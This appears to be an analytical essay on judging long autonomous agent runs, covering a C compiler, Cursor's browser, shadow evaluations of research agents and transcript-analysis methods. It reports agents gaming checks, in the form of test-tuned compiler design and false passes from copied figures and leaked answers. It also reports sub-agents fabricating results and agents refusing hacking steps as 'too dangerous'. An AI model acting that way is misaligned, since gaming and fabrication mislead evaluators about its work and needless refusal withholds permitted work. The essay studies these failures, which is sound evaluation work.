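The figure of 737 also depends mostly on a single query. SQLite took two hours and six minutes to run 42 operations, and that query accounted for about 98% of the time. Without it, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to inefficient code that ran about a billion times. But GCC's version finished the same query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion repetitions, so the two programs probably executed it differently. The agents' compiler may therefore have a specific fault as well as producing slow code in general.

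### Two readings of the compiler

The compiler was a large advance over what earlier agents had produced. Carlini had given the same project to previous Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The task is also hard for people. Regehr thinks many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a tool for processing C code and was still fixing bugs a year later.

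The compiler was poor compared with production compilers. Regehr writes that for people who work on those, it "isn't even a useful prototype". In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team but also calls it a milestone for the industry. Both experts accept that it was an achievement and that it fell well short of production compilers.

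A third standard, and arguably the fairest, is Carlini's original brief, which was to write an optimising compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with GCC and could compile Linux. By that standard the result is a partial success. The compiler handles a lot of code written for GCC, but it depends on GCC for part of the x86 build. It accepts the usual optimisation settings but produces the same output whichever one the user chooses. Shape of Code also found the code for one common optimisation but no sign of that optimisation in the compiled programs.

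Experts also disagreed about whether the agents had written a general compiler or one that worked mainly on its tests. Lattner found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests and predicted that the compiler would not generalise well. The best evidence comes from Regehr, who used the random-program generator YARPGen to find errors in the compiler, reduced each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the error. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs revealed no errors, and neither did about 200,000 programs from Csmith, a second generator that Regehr had not used to guide the fixes.

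Before the fixes, the compiler handled 14 of 101 Csmith programs incorrectly. The improvement suggests that its basic design was sound, at least for the part of C that these generators cover. The improvement doesn't count toward the original run's result, because an expert and a second agent did the extra work. But the original run ended much closer to a correct compiler than the 14% error rate suggests.

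### How tests and GCC made the task easier

Most of Carlini's effort went into the agents' surroundings, which included finding good test suites, writing checks for real programs, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that did this.

When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, those files were not the problem. If it failed, the agents could hand some of the files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

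Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in this project as monitoring, which understates it. Carlini never wrote the compiler's code, but he changed the tests in response to the agents' mistakes, which is an intervention and required knowledge of the task. This intervention probably contributed more to the result than all five interventions in the app run.

Few software projects come with such good tests and a correct program to compare against. Lattner argues that current AI does best when success is this easy to check, and adds that GCC and the code behind Clang were clearly in Claude's training data. Cloudflare's reimplementation of the web framework Next.js had similar advantages. Agents reproduced 94% of its functions for about $1,100, but Kapoor and colleagues note that much of the result depended on existing tests and software.

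Human compiler writers can use the same tests, and Lattner learned from GCC when building Clang, so this help doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But the help does limit what the run shows about other work. A firm that wants a new program with no tests and no existing version to copy can't assume that agents would do as well.

### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced its browser in January 2026. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. The post includes a video of rendered pages but no test results and no cost in dollars.

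Most of the post is about coordination. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, but twenty of them worked only about as fast as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. With no agent in charge, they also avoided the difficult parts of the work. Cursor then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. This worked much better, and Lin concluded that adding more agents to a project was more promising than the company had expected.

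Others presented the browser itself as the achievement. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on social media that the company had built a browser and added, "It kind of works", as quoted in *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*. Fortune (2026) reported that the answer to whether agents could sustain such a project was "mostly yes".

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code did not compile. An attempt to build it produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. The project's issue tracker had a similar complaint. The post proposed as a minimum standard that the browser should compile and display a trivial web page.

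Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, tried the browser again three days later, after Cursor had added build instructions. It now compiled and displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, though with obvious faults, and Willison was impressed. The trial shows that the later version met the minimum standard. It doesn't show that the week-long run ended with a working browser, because people or agents could have repaired the code in between. The evidence that it did comes from Cursor's Jordan Topoleski, who told R&D World that after six days the browser had many bugs but could display google.com.

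Lin explained the broken versions in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Cursor let agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed the other agents down. Lin also estimated that at the peak, about 2,000 agents saved thousands of versions an hour. At that rate, the last 100 versions would cover only a few minutes, so they are weak evidence that the code had never compiled. Still, Cursor could have prevented the dispute by identifying one version that worked.

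The interview also qualifies the claim that the agents built the browser from scratch. The agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes most modern pages interactive, because their engine for it was unfinished. They had also copied in Taffy, an existing library that handles part of page layout. Lin had never told them how much they had to write themselves. Lin said Taffy dated from the project's very early days, which suggests that the week-long run started with some existing code.

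The cost is even less clear. Kapoor and colleagues estimate three billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin's post refers to trillions of tokens. During the interview, Lin's screen showed about 13 billion tokens for work on one part of the browser.

The browser was a rough prototype, but Lin said Cursor never meant it to be usable and built it to study how large groups of agents work together. By that standard the project succeeded, since the agents kept producing code for a week and Cursor learned which arrangement worked better.

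### What each run proves

| Run | Was it possible? | How often would it succeed? | Was the product good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | Yes, for a simple app with people handling logins and a restart | Unknown from one full attempt | Usable, with minor defects |
| C compiler | Yes, with excellent tests and GCC for comparison | Unknown | Broad in scope, but too slow and unreliable for normal use |
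| Web browser | Yes for a rough prototype, less certainly within the week | Unknown | Legible pages, but no working JavaScript |

The evidence for the compiler is the strongest of the three because independent specialists examined it in detail. Kapoor and colleagues note that many such reports come only from the experimenters. OpenAI, for example, reported that its GPT-5.3 Codex worked for 25 hours and wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but published no independent evaluation or live demonstration.

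Outsiders who test a finished product can't tell how many attempts came before it. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed two practice runs, which stopped before submission, so their success came on the first full attempt. Carlini disclosed the weaker results of earlier models but not whether Opus 4.6 had tried the project more than once. Lin began experimenting with single agents in November and described some failed designs, but didn't give the number of runs.

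Unreported failures would lower the estimated success rate and raise the cost per success. If three other $20,000 attempts at the compiler had failed, the working compiler would have cost about $80,000. The successful run would still show that agents can write a compiler, unless people had given unreported help with the hardest parts.

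## Single runs reported as failures

Later in 2026, the team behind the iPhone app test gave a similar agent a much harder job, writing an original research paper, and reported that it had failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two *shadow evaluations*, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question behind their own unpublished paper. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

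### Two questions and five runs

The human papers were submissions to the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, which the team calls the Personas paper, asked whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, consists of separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without new training for each table. The goal was an alarm that uses something specific to this kind of model to detect when it has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

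The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the app test. The agent had $3,000 for model use and separate credits for GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), and it could access the web and create sub-agents. The deadline was 120 hours, later extended to 144 (six days). The researchers who wrote the human papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

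| Runs | Agent | Authors' overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on the same questions | Opus 4.8 without reasoning, in OpenClaw | None, because the team thought the papers too weak to send |
| Main run, Personas | Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning, in OpenClaw | 2 of 6 ("Reject") |
| Main run, TabPFN | Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning, in OpenClaw | 1 of 6 ("Strong Reject") |
| One check, TabPFN | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None reported |

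The team counts five runs, but the reported grades come from only two, one for each question. The count also leaves out an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, which could not work effectively in OpenClaw, and dry runs at the maximum reasoning setting, which often timed out. These omissions would matter more if the team had reported a success, because readers would need to know how many tries it took.

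People intervened three times in the main runs. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite their papers. Before the extension, both agents had submitted drafts with notes on what they would do with more time, and their own AI reviewers had rated the drafts "Weak Reject". The team extended the deadline because it wanted to find the best the agents could do, and asked for the rewrite because the drafts were close to unreadable.

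Asking for a rewrite is more substantial help than restarting a crashed process, because it points out a fault in the work. The authors rejected the papers despite this help, which makes the failure more convincing. If they had accepted the papers, readers would have had to ask how much credit belonged to the people who helped.

### How the agents used their time

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried one, saw some positive results and ignored the other two methods, so its exploration ended after five hours. It hoped to show that training a trait into a model would also change untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, and the agent then used much of its computing time to confirm negative results on more models. During the extension it relied on a new method, which failed in a nine-hour test.

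The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then committed to a paper arguing that the kind of alarm requested in its brief could not work. Ten rounds of review and revision followed, each ending in a "Weak Reject", and the agent never went back to look for a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failure modes in the transcripts. For most of them, a complication makes the cause less certain than the behaviour.

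| Failure mode | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Both agents drew conclusions from small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic | A short deadline may encourage small, quick experiments |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They met criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims | Some coauthors blame an inability to let go of early conclusions |
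| Failure to abandon dead ends | The TabPFN agent kept its approach for more than 100 hours | The task offered no way to report that a project had not worked |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent | Agents stop early in many other long tests, so the fault may not be specific to research |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit | Faults in the scaffold erased some of the agents' context |

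Each agent could get criticism from a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the sub-agents never recommended acceptance. According to David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, the agent replaced each idea it dropped with a more limited and duller one.

One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports and gave too little weight to the harsher reviews. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate study of papers by research agents, also concludes that this tool is not trustworthy on its own. The shadow evaluations can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise good research, because those reviewers had no good paper to review, and one that rejected everything would have done equally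 well.

### Which criteria the papers failed

Graded as conference submissions, both papers failed. By other reasonable criteria, the same two runs succeeded.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to the original authors | No | No |
| Within the nine-page limit | No | No |
| Answered the research question | No | No |
| Produced something of interest to the authors | Yes, one surprising result | Yes, but minor |
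| Completed the engineering | Yes, after people repaired one scaffold fault | Yes, after people repaired the same fault |
| Reported results honestly | The team found no deception | The team found no deception |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines, collected reviews by email and produced complete documents. If the question had been whether an agent can do the practical work of a research project, the result could have been reported as a success. Both graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches.

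Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Personas agent's most interesting result was that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa considered this significant because it went against expectations in the field. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, confirmed from experience that the signals that paper's agent had tested inside the model don't work, but objected to the claim, based on a few failed signals, that none could work.

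The TabPFN agent proposed its own alarm, which used only the model's outputs. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat two established methods. On real changes it scored 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with those methods. Nguyen also thought it largely repeated earlier work. The alarm had some value, but it did not meet the brief's requirement to use something specific to TabPFN-style models.

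The honesty criterion deserves more attention than it got in the headline. The team found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft. By contrast, Owen and Bye found that the models in Epoch AI's training-method test overstated their results. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific questions, cites an earlier study in which roughly 80% of the coding agents' tasks had fabricated or invalidated results. The shadow-evaluation agents made one security mistake, when one of them saved an access token in its code repository.

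Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators, nearly all of them coauthors of the paper, to forecast the results. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate of the chance that the original authors would rate a paper at least a weak accept was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The two rejections are strong evidence against only the 95% forecast. They fit the median forecast well, since two papers with independent 30% chances would both fail 49% of the time.

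Nine of the eleven respondents who answered the question about engineering expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, which was too pessimistic. Ten of the twelve respondents correctly expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take.

They also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would meet a more moderate standard. The survey defined this as answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or impressing the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues wrote their criteria down in advance but applied this one loosely. They compare the 60% forecast with the minor findings that interested the graders, which is a lower bar than the survey's. By the survey's wording, the agents probably failed, unless an impressive literature review is enough.

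### What a rejection from NeurIPS means

Conference reviewers disagree so often that a single decision is weak evidence about a paper. NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, half of the variation in scores was subjective and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted.

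These figures imply that rejections are more repeatable than acceptances. If the committees disagree on 25% of papers, the first committee accepts and the second rejects about 12.5%. Those are half of the first committee's acceptances, so it accepts about 25% of papers and rejects 75%. The second committee would accept the other 12.5% on which they disagree, which is about one in six of the papers the first committee rejected.

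The chance of a different verdict depends on how clear the first one was. In a simple model, scores follow a bell curve, half of their variance comes from the paper and half from the committee, and the top quarter of papers get in. This model roughly reproduces the experiments' results and gives the following chances.

| First committee's score | Chance that a second committee accepts |
|---|---|
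| Just below the threshold | 35% |
| Average for a submission | 22% |
| One standard deviation below average | 9% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 3% |

On the graders' scale, 3 is a borderline reject and 4 is a borderline accept, so grades of 2 and 1 are much less likely to be bad luck than two 3s would be. The model doesn't apply exactly, because each agent's paper got one non-blind expert review and didn't go before a committee.

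A clear rejection also helps to separate weak researchers from ordinary ones. Under these assumptions, NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of human submissions, so even if an incapable agent's papers were always rejected, a rejection alone would be only about a third more likely for the agent than for an ordinary human researcher. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of human submissions and half of an incapable agent's papers would get the lowest grade. That grade would then be ten times as likely for the agent.

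Both papers fell far below the acceptance threshold, which partly makes up for having only two runs. With no acceptances in two runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is 0 to 84%, and an agent that writes acceptable papers half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. But such an agent would probably have some near misses among its failures, so these two results are stronger evidence against a high success rate than the interval alone.

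Single acceptances are easier to produce by luck, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, disclosed that it had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also discloses four attempts to produce a paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors.

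The choice of venue can also decide whether a run counts as a success. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two AI models review five papers by research agents. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, but "borderline" or "no" for a main conference. Muse Wonder was stricter, giving a clear yes for a workshop in only three of its ten reviews and a no for the main conference in all ten. A team aiming for a workshop could have reported success with papers that would fail at the conference level Kirgis and colleagues chose.

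### Whether the graders were fair

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have marked down an approach because it differed from theirs. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers rated AI hypotheses based on puzzles in their own papers. An earlier version of the abstract reported that the 6,749 participants favoured ideas resembling their own. They worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and rated short hypotheses rather than full papers, so the size of any such bias in the shadow evaluations is unknown.

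Africa's review hints that the Personas agent was judged on more than its brief asked for. The brief asked for a way to shift behaviour by changing weights, evidence about whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on behaviour the agent had not directly trained. The agent's paper covered all three, though its attempts to elicit harmful behaviour failed. Africa commented in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but would have left this out of a real review. Part of that point was to give researchers a space of traits to search when they train new personas, which the brief did not mention.

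The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one author of the TabPFN paper, Stephan Rabanser, was on the evaluation's core team. Africa and another author of the Personas paper had predicted the result of the work they graded.

Kirgis and colleagues concede that the reviews were not blind, but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge what they have released. The agents' own AI reviewers are better support for this reply, because they saw only the finished papers and had no competing work, yet found many of the same faults. They shared Africa's objection that the Personas agent had hand-picked its traits and Nguyen's objection to the sweeping negative claim in the TabPFN paper. The AI reviewers were milder, usually recommending a "Weak Reject", so the graders' history may have affected how harsh their verdicts were more than whether they were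 negative.

The shadow evaluations also lacked a human baseline. METR had measured its maintainers' strictness by mixing human patches in with the agents' work, but here the authors could hardly have graded their own papers blind. Kirgis and colleagues call the human papers high-quality, but they published before NeurIPS made its decisions, so they do not report whether either got in. The Personas paper has since come out as a preprint, but that doesn't show that NeurIPS accepted it. If NeurIPS rejected both human papers, "fell short of NeurIPS standards" would be a much less damaging description of the agents' papers.

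Another weakness is that the authors did not set conditions for success before seeing what the agents had done. *Into the Unknown* makes this criticism of the test with two unpublished papers. For its own test, the paper had scientists set conditions in advance for research directions that nobody had yet pursued. Conditions fixed in advance would have shown whether the Personas paper failed at the stated task or at a purpose its grader had in mind.

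### Time, money and the obligation to write a paper

The agents had to produce a paper, whereas a human researcher whose ideas have all failed can drop the project or write nothing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative result, but argue that a human would have changed direction much earlier, while there was still time to try something else. The requirement helps to explain why the agent submitted a weak paper, but not why it stopped looking for ideas after fourteen hours.

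The human authors spent months on their papers and used many more GPU hours, which also complicates the comparison with the agents' six days. The team replies that it gave the agents only one question from each paper, set the budgets using the authors' own estimates, and saw neither agent use its full allowance. The graders also criticized the choice and interpretation of experiments more than their number, so the team concludes that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

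That is a plausible prediction, but the runs tested it only weakly. Neither paper succeeded with the extra 24 hours, and the agents stopped with money left, so the budget did not force them to stop. A larger effort might still have succeeded, since tests on other long tasks have found that an agent that stops with money left may do better if someone prompts it to continue or restarts it with a fresh approach.

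The reply about unused money doesn't hold for the GPT-5.6 Sol run, because that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to test a candidate solution on a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. More money might well have improved its paper.

Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure to manage resources, although the Opus agents spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too fast. A category that includes both will fit almost any unsuccessful run. The evidence for the other shared failures is better. Like the Opus agents, GPT-5.6 Sol ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and submitted badly formatted figures. It improved on Opus in one respect by finding and using a dataset with a real change in the data.

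### The scaffold and the untested models

A fault in OpenClaw crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's fix restarted the session and directed the agent back to its files, but the agent lost some accumulated context each time. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. These losses could have contributed to the drift from instructions and the failure to return to earlier ideas.

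The team doubts that the restarts mattered, because the two runs had very different numbers of them but produced papers of similar quality. The run with more restarts got the lower grade, but the runs also differed in their questions and graders, so the comparison can't show whether restarts had an effect. The check with GPT-5.6 Sol is more persuasive. It used OpenAI's own scaffold, so the failure on the TabPFN question did not depend on OpenClaw. Nobody repeated the Personas question in a second scaffold.

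Before the main runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using transcripts from the pilots. It made broad changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. Turning on extra-high reasoning worked better, improving both the literature reviews and the writing. The pilots failed overall, as the main runs did, but the comparison shows that one setting can change the quality of an agent's research.

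Cong Lu, who helped to create the AI Scientist, argued in an interview with *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold could easily solve some of their problems (carried in Chinese in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026). Sayash Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance, even extending the deadline. Eleven of the twelve forecasters had also thought that a better scaffold would or might fix a failure to meet the moderate standard. The result still holds for the agents the team tested, but Lu's objection limits what it shows about the models inside them.

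The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A stronger model might therefore have been able to do the work, and the result is weak evidence about models released since July.

### From early evidence to "can't yet"

The paper's title is a question, and its subtitle is "early evidence from two case studies". The team's companion post keeps the subtitle, but its headline is firmer, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In the post, the team calls the findings tentative and lists the small sample as a limitation. People who read only the headline won't learn that the grades came from two runs of one agent.

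"Can't" is also a claim about ability, and a failed run is weaker evidence that an agent lacks an ability than a successful run is that it has one. The generous budget, the extension and the second agent make the headline more reasonable than it would be after one ordinary run. But the evidence directly supports the narrower claim that two well-equipped agents failed to answer questions of this kind. The paper sometimes goes beyond its title, as when its introduction describes the results as early evidence that current models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions".

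News coverage was blunter still. Buntz (2026) was titled *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and the headline in *Nature* was "AI isn't ready to research itself". Both headlines omit that the agents completed the engineering, which most of the forecasters had not expected, so a reader could think that the agents had achieved nothing.

The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A failure fits that view, so readers have reason to examine the choices that could have led to it. The researchers chose the questions, the scaffold and the standard for success, and decided how to describe the failures. They tried to limit their influence by running pilots, setting generous budgets, recruiting collaborators with other views and publishing their disagreements. They are interested in adding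 critics to the core team as adversarial collaborators in future evaluations.

Publishing the records is a useful safeguard, but the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper from the TabPFN run because the TabPFN paper was not yet public. Outsiders could therefore check the Personas result much more thoroughly than the TabPFN result, which had the lower grade and was the only one the team tested with a second model.

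### Follow-up tests

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluation with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. In August, Kapoor told *Nature* that this work was under way. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the original two grades remain the only ones from the team's shadow evaluations.

Other researchers have since found similar failures with more runs. In *Into the Unknown*, published in October, nine agents wrote 135 papers following up on published research, and none met all the conditions that the scientists had set. The agents received a specific direction from the original paper's author, so their failures are harder to blame on a poor choice of topic. This result makes the shadow evaluations look less like an unlucky pair of runs. But it doesn't show how far the agents' papers fell short, because many could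 have met most of the conditions and still failed.

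## What reading the transcripts adds

A transcript shows how the agent reached the outcome that the score records. Reading it may reveal that a run was wrongly scored as a pass, that a failure had nothing to do with the agent's ability, or that the agent did most of the work in a failed run.

### How a transcript changes a verdict

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues collect examples of false passes, which a grader would accept if it checked only the final answer. Some coding agents found later versions of the code in the project's history. Others were supposed to reproduce a paper's figures by running its scripts, but copied the figures from a text file. Agents in hacking tests found the answers on blogs.

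A shortcut that works is still a success for someone who needed only that one answer. But evaluators usually want to predict how an agent will do on other work, where nobody has posted the answer.

The paper's main case study is about undeserved failures by 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers first looked at tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for language-model judges, then checked the judges' findings by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

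That doubling comes almost entirely from halving the number of tasks. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks means 10.4 tasks passed consistently, and 40% on 25 means 10, so the agents had consistently passed almost none of the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that were merely very hard would have nearly doubled the score too, so the conclusion that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by half depends on the hand checks.

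Transcripts can reveal partial success that isn't reflected in the score, as with the CORE-Bench agent that ran out of time after computing the right value. They can also reveal weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the corrected airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pressed for something the policy forbade.

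### The seven-step procedure

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of reading. Its example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test.

| Step | What the analyst does | In the example |
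|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | States a broad question and learns how the test worked | Did the evaluation work as intended? |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Puts the records in a searchable database and removes incomplete runs | The database held 1,247 transcripts |
| 3. Explore them | Reads a sample by hand before automating anything | Some agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" |
| 4. Refine the question | Picks signs that someone could detect and count | Did refusals cause the failures? |
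| 5. Develop a scanner | Writes a keyword search or instructions for a model judge | Keywords missed many refusals, so a model sorted transcripts into four categories |
| 6. Validate it | Compares its labels with human labels | The two matched in 99% of 400 samples |
| 7. Use the results | Counts, compares or reruns | The researchers counted each model's refusals |

Analysts may be tempted to skip the third step. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that came suspiciously fast, runs that ended near a limit, and tasks on which repeated runs gave different results. In the sixth step, analysts should also check transcripts that the scanner did not flag, to find the cases it missed. Model judges also make strange mistakes. For example, an early version of the refusal scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge in the transcript instead of grading it.

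The 99% match is less reassuring than it looks. One of the researchers supplied the labels, although the paper advises that human raters should ideally not know what result the researchers expect. The team then used the validation results to widen one category and checked the new version against the same samples. The match shows that the scanner could apply one researcher's definition, but that definition is debatable because it counts an agent that gave up and declared a challenge unsolvable as refusing it. An evaluator who excuses refusals would then also excuse some agents that weren't good enough to solve the challenge.

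The procedure works best with many transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for example, describes a search of 6,390 transcripts, which showed that refusals and faulty tools had affected some of the scores. An evaluator with only one long run has to compare parts of its transcript instead.

### How Transect divides up a long run

Transect, an open-source tool that Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, is for transcripts too long to read in full. The analyst first lists and defines activities, such as building a benchmark or drafting the manuscript, then uses the same list for every run of that kind of evaluation. Fixing the list in advance stops the analyst from inventing categories to suit a story about a particular run.

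The software numbers the agents' outputs to make a timeline. Ordinary programs add recorded facts, such as token use, messages from people, and the points where the scaffold condensed the agent's context. Language-model judges then label each activity with a category from the analyst's list, or mark it as fitting none of them. The analyst can use one judge, ask the same judge several times, or use several different models. The report shows how far the judgements agreed and links each label to the passage it describes, so readers can check it.

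Despite these safeguards, the software still lets an analyst write the list after studying the run it will describe. And if the analyst doesn't specify which attempt at a task to examine, Transect picks the earliest successful one, which could mislead readers about an agent that usually fails.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the TabPFN question. This run was separate from the five in the published shadow evaluations, which used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agent got far more human attention. A human operator sent it 57 messages, many of which provided permissions, resources or login details. Sub-agents produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens.

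Judges labelled only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs as proposing a hypothesis. Reviewing and writing the paper used about three-quarters of the tokens that Transect counts as new work, while thinking of solutions used less than 0.2%. Checks against three online registries could not confirm 18 of the finished paper's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. The unconfirmed references may still be real, but the difference is large enough to justify checking them.

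The shortage of hypotheses fits the main runs, where the agents gave up their early ideas and polished negative results. But Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could give each output only one main label, so they may have missed ideas that came up during other work. The labels also covered only the lead agent, which handed the work to a sub-agent both times it turned to hypotheses, so they would not show any new ideas the sub-agent had.

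### Two models that failed in different ways

Transcripts can also show that models with similar scores have different weaknesses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the games that come without instructions and that GPT-6 Astra later mastered. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. It then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand.

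Both models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, and both mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris. But Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any.

In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required Opus to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered. The first level's score was correct, but it was poor evidence that Opus had understood the game.

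The contrast between the models is less certain than these examples suggest. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in a mode meant to make the model describe its thinking more explicitly. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may produce more interpretations, which could account for some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision.

The scaffold may also have caused some failures that ARC Prize attributes to the models. Both models would beat a level, then fail to apply what they had learned to the next one. GPT-5.6 Sol later did almost three times as well in a scaffold that kept its reasoning. An analyst who reads only the model's words can easily mistake lost memory for a failure to learn.

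### Expectations, agreement and sample size

What analysts find in transcripts can depend on their expectations and definitions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that, in the shadow evaluations, they may have noticed failures they expected more readily than others. Coauthors who read the same logs disagreed about what caused the failures. The team reported no significant reward hacking, which it defined as deceiving the reviewers into giving an unsupported paper a high score, but some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a similar fault.

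A fixed vocabulary moves these choices to an earlier stage but doesn't remove them. In the Transect demonstration, judges labelled 56 outputs as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence. A single category for scientific thinking that combined these with hypothesising would have covered 15% of the lead agent's outputs, whereas hypothesising alone covered 0.3%. Both figures would be accurate, but the combined category would make the agent look much more thoughtful.

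Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the demonstration, five judgements of the same output were unanimous about 82% of the time. All five came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had also produced the output, so they probably contained the same errors. Transect's report therefore flags average agreement above 95% for inspection, as well as agreement below 80%.

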